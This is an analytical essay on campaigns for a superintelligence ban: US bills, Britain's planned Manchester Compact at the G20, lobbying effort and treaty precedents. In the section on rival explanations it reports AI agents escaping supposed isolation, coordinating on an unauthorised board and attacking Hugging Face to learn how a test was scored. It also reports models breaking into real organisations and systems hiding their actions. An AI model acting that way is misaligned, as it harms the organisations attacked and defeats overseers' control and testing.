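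The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June, Trump created a process that lets developers share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September, six days after Sanders introduced his bill, Trump signed an accord on superintelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Courts cannot enforce the accord, and it does not limit what the companies may build.

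The accord has some value for treaty advocates if the auditors learn how to check a company's claims, since treaty inspectors would need the same skills. It could also hinder a treaty, because the president can cite it whenever Congress or another government asks for binding rules.

### Narrower bills

Several bills in Congress would regulate AI companies without stopping their work. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would require developers to take part in a government testing programme and defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That definition covers the largest models in the table above but not GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. A company that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day. By June 2026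 the bill had not moved since its referral to the Senate committee that later received Sanders's bill (LegisLetter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*).

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, worked on another approach. Their draft would give the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards a legal basis and define a role for independent verification organisations, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office. The two also wrote the FRONTIER Act. After the election Trahan was revising that bill, and Politico reported that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Her version would require companies to report more safety incidents and to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little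 human involvement.

Under that last requirement, a company could continue automated AI research, which Casar wanted to prohibit, but would have to tell the government about it. Treaty advocates might accept this as a first step, since governments cannot limit research they do not know about.

Some safety campaigners also preferred a narrower law. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but asked for "a more measured approach". He did support international action, and had called earlier that month for an enforceable and verifiable agreement between Trump and Xi.

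### Data centres and superintelligence

In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result does not separate voters worried about extinction from those worried about their electricity bills, though supporters of a ban could cite it as a mandate.

Landes reports that communities held about 45 local votes on data centres during the midterms and passed about 33 restrictive measures, mostly because of utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. These results gave politicians a reason to control where companies build and who pays for the power, but they are weak evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence. A company could satisfy most of those voters by building elsewhere or paying for its own electricity. The White House had already obtained voluntary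 promises from companies on power supply and costs.

Sanders has also cited a poll in which 97% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety. The figure is so high because wanting such rules is compatible with almost any position other than complete deregulation. The Future of Life Institute's survey is better evidence, despite its sponsor, because its questions were directly about superhuman AI.

Opposition to data centres may still help a halt indirectly, since fewer data centres mean less computing power. It also unites people who disagree about nearly everything else. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that Sanders and Bannon had both taken up the cause. The alliance could disappear once electricity bills stop rising, but a halt to superintelligence might need support for decades.

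### Is Congress the best target for treaty advocates?

Treaty advocates have good reasons to concentrate on Washington. The United States can regulate the companies that train many of the most advanced models, and its export rules affect developers elsewhere. A licensing department would also know which companies were training large models and where. The United States would have to supply this information under almost any treaty with inspections, and pledges in Britain or Canada cannot provide it.

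An American ban might also make a treaty easier to propose. In November 1969 Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature less than three years later. The precedent is only partly encouraging. American officials doubted that biological weapons were of much military use, whereas Trump considers superintelligence decisive and several American companies have invested heavily in reaching it. The Soviet Union also went on to violate the convention.

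Acting first would be risky if other countries did not follow. A pause in the United States alone would gain little time, according to the six-month estimate by Scher and colleagues. It might also leave American negotiators with less to offer in exchange for Chinese limits. Gabriel Alfour's reply to Canadian MPs was that nobody gains from a superintelligence they cannot control, but this does not address the valuable systems just short of that point, which American companies would also give up.

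The bill's politics may be a greater problem for a treaty than its content. The open letter had let Republicans support a prohibition without following a Democrat. Before an election, Sanders and Casar instead put the demand in a bill from the progressive wing that would also create a large new federal department. This gave Republican senators who might have listened to Bannon a partisan reason to vote no, and a treaty would need at least eleven of them.

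Climate policy shows how domestic politics can undermine a treaty. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without requiring developing countries, including China, to limit theirs. Bill Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Climate policy then became one of the clearest divisions between the parties, and later presidents repeatedly reversed each other's decisions. Other countries could hardly rely on a superintelligence treaty if the US commitment to it changed with each election.

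Still, there were signs that AI had not yet gone the same way. In September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills. In November two Democrats and a Republican launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which soon had more than two dozen members. The caucus wants to reduce the dangers of AI while keeping American leadership in it, which is far from a ban, but it could help win Republican votes. An extreme proposal can also make a moderate one look acceptable. The Risk Evaluation Act had already been stuck for a year when Sanders introduced his bill, so he can hardly have caused the delay.

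The Senate has approved arms treaties even when the parties were bitterly divided. In December 2010, thirteen Republicans joined Democrats to approve New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia that President Obama had negotiated and military leaders supported. Unless Trump changes his mind, advocates of a superintelligence treaty won't have a president who supports one before January 2029. Until then, they may gain more by recruiting Republican senators than by adding Democrats to a bill Trump would veto.

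## Britain's plan for a G20 agreement on AI in Manchester

With Trump opposed to binding limits on AI, treaty advocates needed another government to take the lead. Britain offered to do so, but on much milder terms than theirs. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees, that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

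The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its members produce 85% of the world's output and are home to two-thirds of its people, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Unlike a coalition of middle powers, it includes both the United States and China. Taiwan and the Netherlands are both important to the chip supply chain, but Taiwan is not a member and the Netherlands belongs only through the EU.

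### Four guardrails and a warning

Burnham wants countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* spells this out in four "guardrails", which are goals rather than rules:

- **Control:** AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency:** Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
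- **Independent checks:** Outside experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- **Beneficial use:** AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, to pursue the technology's benefits and manage its dangers. The AI Security Institute had a few weeks at most to publish details of new international standards, which were due before the G20 summit in Miami in December. Burnham offered the institute's help to other governments and to AI companies, but did not require any company to accept it.

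His warning relied on a letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell. Their main judgement, which they called highly uncertain, was that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (Self 2026, *Burnham*). They found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. This trend would end in recursive self-improvement, and they warned that clear signs of it might appear only once it was under way.

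That last point weakens the government's answer to campaigners. In September the Cabinet Office had promised to base its policy on evidence from tests, but the government's own institute was now saying that the decisive evidence might come too late to act on.

### What the plan took from the campaigners

The table compares the plan with requests in the legislators' September letter, the red lines call, ControlAI's draft bill and an earlier ControlAI brief on its policies for Britain.

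| Request | Who made it | Manchester plan |
|---|---|---|
| Use the 2027 G20 presidency | September letter | Yes |
| Keep AI under human control | All of them | Yes, as the first guardrail |
| Ban superintelligence | September letter, draft bill | No |
| Prohibit autonomous self-improvement | ControlAI's brief | Burnham calls it a danger but proposes no prohibition |
| License frontier developers | ControlAI's brief | No |
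| Make the institute a regulator with legal powers | ControlAI's brief | No, companies can choose to use it |
| Verify compliance | Red lines call, draft bill | Independent checks, but no stated right of access |
| Make the agreement binding | Red lines call | Not mentioned |
| Begin with willing states | September letter | Under discussion, according to a Politico source |

Read strictly, the first guardrail would go further than the table suggests. If people must be able to tell when an AI system goes wrong and step in, a developer should not build one that nobody can control. The institute sees no reliable evidence that today's techniques will work on much stronger systems, so a developer could not currently show that such a system met the guardrail and would have to wait. This would be close to the conditional prohibition in the open letter of October 2025. But Burnham did not say who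 would have to prove control or what would happen to a company that could not. Without rules on these points, a company could claim to comply because its present models have an off switch.

The institute's standards may therefore matter more to treaty advocates than the wording of the compact. A standard would act as a conditional halt if it required developers to demonstrate control before training a larger model, but not if it only described good testing practice.

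### How a G20 text could acquire force

G20 leaders usually issue declarations like those of the AI summits, and the G20 Research Group (2024) describes the AI principles they adopted in 2019 as non-binding. Those principles already include transparency, safety and accountability, so an agreement in Manchester would mainly add incident reporting and independent checks on developers.

G20 members have found it easy to agree on AI in general terms. In *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race*, Turobov (2025) examined nine years of the group's documents and found that its approach stayed cooperative through changes of presidency and rivalry between the great powers. This is an encouraging sign for the forum, but the documents required little of any government, and none gave foreign experts a right to inspect an American or Chinese laboratory.

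Burnham's model is the 2009 London summit, where Gordon Brown convened the G20 during the financial crisis. The leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, and in 2010 they endorsed the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Most members wrote Basel III into their own law, so regulators can punish a bank that breaks it even though it is not a treaty. An AI compact could become enforceable in the same way if governments made the institute's standards conditions for training or selling a model. In 2009, however, banks had already collapsed and every government wanted to limit the damage. Governments now disagree about whether AI will cause a comparable disaster, and some expect to gain a great deal if it does not.

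### Two decisions, ten weeks apart

Whether the campaign influenced Burnham depends partly on when he decided what.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 April | Technology Secretary Liz Kendall says Britain will work with other middle powers on AI security |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| July | Burnham becomes prime minister |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses break-ins by its models |
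| Early September | All G20 members endorse the American "Carolina Principles" |
| 8–9 September | Sobel introduces his bill, the government rejects a ban, and two Anthropic researchers warn of human extinction |
| 11 September | More than 70 MPs and peers send Burnham their letter |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| 22 September | Burnham tells the UN that AI will be at the centre of the G20 year |
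| 25 September | The United States announces an AI dialogue with China |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi discuss military AI in Shenzhen |
| Week of 23 November | A cyberattack disrupts the Department for Work and Pensions |
| 28 November | Burnham talks to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind |
| 30 November | Burnham announces the Manchester Compact |

In his UN speech, Burnham said that Britain would seek "one set of global principles and standards" (translated from Diena.lt's Lithuanian report, *Andy Burnhamas*), with the aims of transparency, access and safe development. He had therefore chosen the G20 and its subject by 22 September. By 30 November he had made loss of human control his main theme and named the agreement.

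The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the Shenzhen meeting and the institute's letter could explain the second choice, but all three came too late to explain the first. The institute may, however, have given the same advice earlier.

### Testing the rival explanations

The July incidents were the most dramatic events before the UN speech. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, were taking a test of hacking skills. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. On 30 July Anthropic admitted that its models had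 broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

MPs' questions give some evidence that these events changed British policy. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a select committee asked what the Hugging Face incident meant for Britain's safety rules and whether voluntary commitments from companies were still sufficient. Burnham's own statements are weaker evidence. Hornung (2026) reports in *Burnham* that he told The Economist in November that without global agreements "the risks of recent times will magnify". In the press accounts of his evidence to the Liaison Committee, he cites neither incident, though he did say it was "unbelievable" how much the issue had grown in importance since he took office in July. The incidents probably made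 AI safety a subject that he could not leave to a junior minister, but they did not persuade the government to accept a ban in September.

The institute's influence is much easier to trace. Burnham read its main judgement aloud to the committee, and the standards and independent checks he proposed extend its existing work, as one would expect if its findings drove the decision. In April, after the institute found that Anthropic's Mythos model was far better at hacking than any other it had tested, ministers wrote to business leaders about the danger, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. Eastern Eye reports that in later tests AI systems attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hid their actions without being told to.

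The government's language on loss of control also moved closer to the institute's. In March, Narayan (2026) told an MP in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that "many experts" took the possibility seriously. In November, the Prime Minister presented it as a danger that governments had to prevent. Still, when Burnham asked for the letter to be published, he may have been using it to justify a decision he had already made. The institute had also been reporting worrying results since the spring, and these had not led to a plan of this kind, so something else probably made him listen.

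The companies' calls for pacing, a deliberate slowing of frontier AI without a ban on its end point, came ten days before the UN speech. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). In a second part, published in November, Amodei suggested principles for legislation, including risk assessments, testing, audits and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

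The companies may have shaped the plan, but the evidence is inconclusive. The guardrails look more like Amodei's list than ControlAI's, and most of what Amodei asked of the UN Security Council in September has a counterpart in the British plan. But the institute tests these companies' models and would probably have recommended similar checks. The plan also omits one of Amodei's main ideas, since none of the guardrails would slow development. Burnham rang Amodei and Hassabis two days before the announcement and asked what governments should be doing. That was probably too late to change much, although officials may have talked to the companies earlier.

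The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions called mainly for better cyber defences, and Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences. He also promised an amendment on whether new cybersecurity rules should cover government services. He told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools, though investigators had not established who was responsible. He said Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The attack gave him a vivid example for his warning, but he had committed the G20 year to AI two months earlier.

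Burnham does not seem to have been responding to the US–China dialogue, though it could have encouraged him by making an agreement look possible. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted on 14 September that fears of catastrophe had already put AI at the top of the two leaders' agenda, so British officials knew before the UN speech that they would discuss it. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that, after the meeting, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". One would expect a response to these talks to mention them or to shape the compact around them, but when The Economist asked Burnham in November whether Britain could bring the two countries together on AI, he said "that feels challenging".

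### How much the campaign can claim

The campaign's best evidence that it influenced Burnham is the timing of the September letter. The signatories asked him to pursue an agreement through the G20 presidency, and eleven days later he announced in a speech that he would put AI at the centre of that presidency. ControlAI had also briefed the Prime Minister's office by then, so its staff had a way to reach the people who planned the speech.

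But Britain was due to take over the presidency anyway, and a new prime minister looking for an international issue had an obvious reason to use it. Governments usually spend months preparing their priorities for a G20 year, so British officials may have been discussing the idea before the letter. Several explanations, including the campaign, also fit the timing equally well, because the letter, Amodei's essay and the warnings from Anthropic's researchers all appeared within five days.

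A request that only the campaigners had made would be a stronger sign of their influence. The clearest example is the ban, which Burnham left out. In the published quotations, he does not use "superintelligence" or "extinction", the two words on which ControlAI built its campaign. He shares its concern about AI that improves itself, but the institute's letter is enough to explain that. No minister has named pressure from legislators as a reason for the plan.

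Burnham has admitted that he at first needed persuading to give the AI minister a separate seat in Cabinet, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. The summary does not identify who persuaded him. The campaign's claim would be much stronger if it turned out that a legislator ControlAI had briefed persuaded him, or if officials' emails showed that they had discussed the September letter before the UN speech.

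The institute probably shaped what Burnham asked for, and the events of July and early September probably made him willing to ask. The campaign may have made the G20 seem a more natural place to ask. Britain would probably have pursued some common standards without the campaign, because Kendall had already promised in April to share the institute's methods with other countries. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes her as saying many of them were "extremely interested".

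### Would slower development make anyone safer?

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI had rejected pacing in September, soon after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for it. Miotti argued that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat", because the companies would still be heading for a system that nobody could control, and delay would not make it less deadly. On 23 September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

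The objection is right that pacing has no rule for when to stop, but "nothing" is too strong if people use the extra time well. Suppose that superintelligence is four years away and that researchers have a 5% chance each year of finding a reliable way to control it. Halving the pace of development would give them four extra years, and a 19% chance of success in that time (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19). The numbers are invented, and the benefit would shrink if researchers needed the most advanced models for their work or if competitors who had not agreed to slow down caught up. A 19% chance of avoiding catastrophe would still be worth a great deal, but it leaves an 81% chance of failure, which is why the advocates want a prohibition that lasts until someone succeeds.

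The other reply to Miotti is that governments may accept pacing because it lets them keep the industry and its tax revenue, and because the companies have asked for it. The British government refused a ban within hours of seeing the bill, but Burnham was ready to seek independent checks and incident reporting.

This argument would be stronger if the Manchester plan included any pacing. Unless governments adopted the strict reading of the first guardrail, companies could follow all four and still train larger models as fast as they can buy chips. Like the White House accord, the compact could train people whom a treaty would need as inspectors, but it could also give ministers an excuse to go no further. Treaty advocates therefore have reason to support the compact while pressing for a rule on what developers must do when they cannot demonstrate control.

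Miotti's route to a ban resembles the British plan more in form than in content. He wants strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and sign bilateral agreements, rather than create a global regulator. They would use their control over AI chips to verify compliance and deter others. Britain has no such control on its own, so his plan depends on the United States even more than Burnham's does.

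### The way from Miami to Manchester

Burnham will have to persuade governments that endorsed nearly the opposite approach in September. The Carolina Principles, which Britain also accepted, call for rules that address demonstrated harms rather than hypothetical ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Twelve weeks later, Britain's prime minister asked the same group to guard against a danger that his own advisers call highly uncertain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supported the American approach at the September meeting and argued that companies rather than public officials should be responsible for the safety of their products (The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026)).

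Agreement on the principles may be fairly shallow. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology policy chief, raised the danger of rogue AI models at the meeting and said it would not be easy for so many countries to agree. TechRepublic saw China's support as tactical, since light international rules help the leading companies in both superpowers.

Washington and Beijing have accepted human control in at least one field. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that AI alone should never authorise a major military operation. China was more cautious, saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentioning no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government explained how it would apply the principle or check the other's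 compliance (TechRadar's *Trump et Xi Jinping s'accordent*). Both leaders could therefore probably sign up to Burnham's central phrase, perhaps because it does not yet commit anyone to much.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in September, in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, that Britain presents itself as an "honest broker" between the powers. Yet on the day of his UN speech Burnham announced an AI partnership with the US military, which may make Chinese officials doubt his neutrality. Russia's membership of the G20 is a further complication, because the group works by consensus and Burnham has said that British sanctions will keep Vladimir Putin out of the country. At a G20 event in Atlanta in October, the organisers cancelled the group photograph because European diplomats would not pose with the Russian foreign minister.

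British officials do not seem to expect a quick result. According to the Greek summary of Politico's analysis, few people know what form the compact will take. Burnham was likely to begin with private talks and avoid any substantial move in Miami, where he was to take over the G20 presidency from Trump. One senior figure familiar with the discussions wanted something close to "a coalition of the willing". Another said that success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Some of Burnham's more technically minded colleagues mocked his "unbelievable" remark in WhatsApp groups.

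Canada is the most obvious first member of such a coalition. In October Britain and Canada agreed to work on security standards both could recognise, to share sensitive information and perhaps to test models together, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Britain would bring the strongest testing body. The Associated Press (2026) puts the budget of its American counterpart at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's. But the British institute still depends on the companies' consent. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data firm Datactic, told ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should make transparency a condition of operating in the country, because the laboratories were unlikely to offer it voluntarily.

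Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the November 2027 summit before acting, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute's measurements support his point. It had found that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete unaided was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in under five. At one doubling every five months, that length would grow more than fivefold between Burnham's announcement and the summit in Manchester (2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3).

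## What the cases have in common and how much leverage they found

By early December 2026, only the mildest of the seven efforts, Britain's Manchester Compact, had become a government's policy. The table compares it with the other six.

| Case | What is asked | Who could grant it | What a supporter commits to | Cost, where known | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | A halt enforced through limits on compute and research | The United States and China, then other states | Inspections, chip registers and bans on some research | Four lead authors | No known government interest |
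| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Prohibitions on specific uses and behaviours | UN members, or a willing group of them | The idea of red lines, without a list | Three organising groups, seven months to launch | No red lines and no negotiations |
| ControlAI's UK pledge | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | The UK government | A name on a public statement | About three staff for 16 months | 125 names by May, no regulation |
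| Sobel's bill | A UK ban and a push for a treaty | Parliament, in practice the government | A ban that ministers oppose | ControlAI staff and a parliamentary lawyer | Introduced, very unlikely to pass |
| Canadian campaign | Negotiation of an international ban | Canada could propose it, but other states would have to agree | A verified ban treaty | One employee for about nine months | 33 politicians, no government support for a ban |
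| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent US ban and a temporary pause | Congress and the president | A ban, a new department and long prison terms | About 1.2 ControlAI staff briefing Congress, on a separate draft | In committee, expires in January |
| Manchester Compact | Human control, transparency and outside checks | G20 governments, by consensus | Four broad goals | An institute with a budget of about $80 million a year | Planned for November 2027, no published text |

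### Where support came easily

Advocates usually won supporters and got meetings quickly, then stalled when a government would have had to give something up. The people who backed the strongest requests also tended to have the least power to grant them. Former heads of government signed the red lines call, and backbenchers supported the bans. Serving leaders, who would have to keep their promises, endorsed only broad principles or a new institution with undefined powers.

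Leverage here means how much an activity changes what the deciding governments do, relative to the effort spent. The efforts were small enough that even a slight change in policy could have justified them, but most of the staff time went to places that could not decide the outcome. About three ControlAI employees worked to persuade British legislators. lgonza and a co-writer reported that in the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff had met 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months.

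That is roughly 100 offices for each year of one person's work, compared with about 40 meetings in Britain. The two figures are not equivalent, because many of the Americans they met were assistants, while the British figure counts meetings with politicians. But they suggest that a lack of access did not keep the American effort small. ControlAI is based in London, so it was reasonable to start in Britain. By the spring of 2026, however, another employee in Washington would probably have done more for a treaty than another in Westminster.

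### Regulation, red lines, a ban and a halt

The campaigns often share supporters and vocabulary, but they would affect a developer differently. Suppose a company wants to train a general-purpose model with ten times the compute of any earlier model. Its staff approve every step, and tests of its previous model found no ability to copy itself or resist shutdown.

| Policy | Could the company start the run? | When would the policy end? |
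|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Yes, if it met the safety rules | No planned end |
| Red lines | Yes, unless the new model was likely to cross one | No planned end |
| Ban on superintelligence | Perhaps, depending on the rules for precursors | When legislators repealed it |
| Halt agreement | No, the run would exceed the compute limit | When the parties judged it safe to continue |

These differences matter when advocates count their support. In an article for Persuasion, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI described "more than 150 lawmakers across the UK and Canada" who warn of extinction and call for "binding limits, up to a ban". The total seems to combine the 125 British signatories, who asked for regulation, with the 33 Canadian supporters of a ban treaty. His wording is accurate, but far fewer legislators were known to support a ban. A minister who introduced licensing would have given most of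 the 150 what they signed for, though only a ban would have satisfied them all.

Supporters of a ban and supporters of a halt could also split later. Scher and colleagues at MIRI expect the halt to end if researchers learn to control superintelligence, while Sanders and Casar want a permanent prohibition. The two groups can cooperate while no one has a convincing method of control. If a respected laboratory claimed to have one, some would want to check it and resume work, while others would still oppose resuming.

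Combining milder requests with a call for a ban also has an advantage, since some British signatories of the milder statement later supported the ban. But others may never go further, and governments can satisfy them without agreeing to a ban.

### From a briefing to a working treaty

The advocates rarely write out their theory of change in full, but most of the campaigns rely on some version of this chain:

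**Informed legislators → a government position → an international text → US and Chinese consent → verified compliance**

Treaty advocates have made the most progress with legislators. Davies (2026) reported in November that Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake would lead the first House of Commons debate on regulating advanced AI. That was about two years after ControlAI began briefing British politicians.

Governments have also begun to take positions. Britain wants human control over AI, and Canada and others want an institution to oversee frontier models. None of the governments in these cases supports a ban or a halt, so the advocates' influence is already weaker at this second step than the number of speeches on AI safety suggests.

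An international text needs measurable obligations. On 24 November António Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A drafter would need both, but states have not agreed on either. States can also reject a text for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that Western states particularly opposed the passages on sharing technology and supporting development in Russia's November resolution. MIRI's agreement would offer other countries access to AI infrastructure in return for restraint, so its negotiators might face a similar dispute.

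The United States is further from consenting. Trump told the General Assembly in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also told his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" in official documents with "super intelligence," the campaigners' word for the danger.

Even attendance is uncertain. The US delegation stayed away from the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg and declined to join its declaration, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. China has spoken more favourably of international rules, but its UN ambassador accused certain major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly. China might therefore want limits in general but refuse any that would preserve an American lead.

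The US government does restrict AI when it sees a threat to national security. Miotti writes that after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from it, which forced the company to disable the model. The government is therefore willing to disrupt a leading developer's business. But the measure was meant to keep a powerful system out of foreign hands, and a government can do that while racing to build a stronger one.

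Verification is the last step, and it may get harder while advocates work on the others. Miotti concedes that within a few years, building superintelligence could require too few resources to monitor.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate how a weak link affects the whole chain. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier steps have succeeded, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is their product.

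| Link | Ordinary politics | Crisis without preparation | Crisis with preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed legislators | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A government position | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| An international text | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| US and Chinese consent | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Verified compliance | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Whole chain** | **0.3%** | **2.6%** | **10%** |

In ordinary politics, the result is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.32%, or about one chance in 300. If perfect briefings raised the first figure to 1, the result would rise only to 0.4%, whereas raising the chance of consent from 5% to 10% would double it to 0.64%. Even if the first three links were certain, the result would be 2.5%.

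If consent were certain, the chance would rise to 6.4%. That is still below the 10% chance of a ban that Miotti and his co-authors hoped to buy with $50 million a year, so on these figures they would have to improve the odds of other steps too. A more pessimistic or optimistic reader could choose different numbers. The calculation also leaves out shortcuts, such as a president negotiating directly with Beijing without pressure from legislators.

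A crisis changes the figures most if it makes both superpowers fear the technology more than each other. Preparation then matters because governments have little time to draft a treaty or design inspections. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a crisis before superintelligence. With preparation, the overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.3% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.2%. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from the crisis scenario. Preparation adds about 1.5 percentage points in that case.

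But a crisis could also lower the chance of consent. If an AI system shut down a power grid and each government blamed the other, both might accelerate their programmes. If half of all crises had that effect, the overall chance would fall from 2.3% to about 1.3%. The break-ins of July 2026, a mild crisis, probably helped to put AI on Britain's G20 agenda. In September the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, but Trump also promised that month to encourage superintelligence. An event would probably have to do much more damage, and clearly result from a loss of control, to raise the chance of consent to the figures in the crisis columns.

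### The landmine treaty of 1997

The campaign against anti-personnel mines also left a forum that was not working. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Governments then reviewed the rules on mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decided by consensus. In May 1996 they agreed on new restrictions but not a ban. Five months later, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban elsewhere.

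At the final talks in Oslo, delegates could decide by a two-thirds majority. The American delegation asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. Under Article 17, the resulting convention would take effect six months after any forty countries had ratified it, which happened in March 1999.

Legislators had helped prepare the way. In 1992 the US Congress suspended exports of anti-personnel mines at Senator Patrick Leahy's initiative, and in 1995 Belgium passed the first national ban. This is good evidence for the early part of ControlAI's plan, in which domestic laws come before a treaty.

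The United States, Russia and China have not joined the treaty, but its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, but later rose again. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines cite the treaty as proof that middle powers and civil society can produce binding agreements without the largest military powers.

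The analogy with superintelligence fails mainly at the fourth link of the chain, because a superintelligence ban, unlike a landmine ban, would give its members little protection if the great powers stayed out. Mines were also cheap weapons of limited military value, whereas some leaders expect superintelligence to determine who dominates the world. Campaigners could bring mine victims to meetings, but superintelligence has no victims yet.

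Governments also led the move away from the stalled talks. Canada, Norway, Austria and others supplied the diplomats and conference halls. Superintelligence campaigners have moved to new venues, but no state has yet offered to host negotiations on a ban.

The landmine precedent suits autonomous weapons better. Their use is one of the suggested red lines, and governments discuss them under the same convention that failed to ban mines. UN discussions began in 2013, and talks on a binding treaty recently had another setback, according to Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. A group of willing governments could move the talks elsewhere, and a ban would restrain the countries that joined even if the largest military powers did not.

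### The nuclear weapons ban of 2017

Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons used the UN General Assembly to bypass the nine nuclear-armed states. The Assembly called a conference at which no one had a veto, and in July 2017 delegates adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. None of the nuclear-armed states took part. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join.

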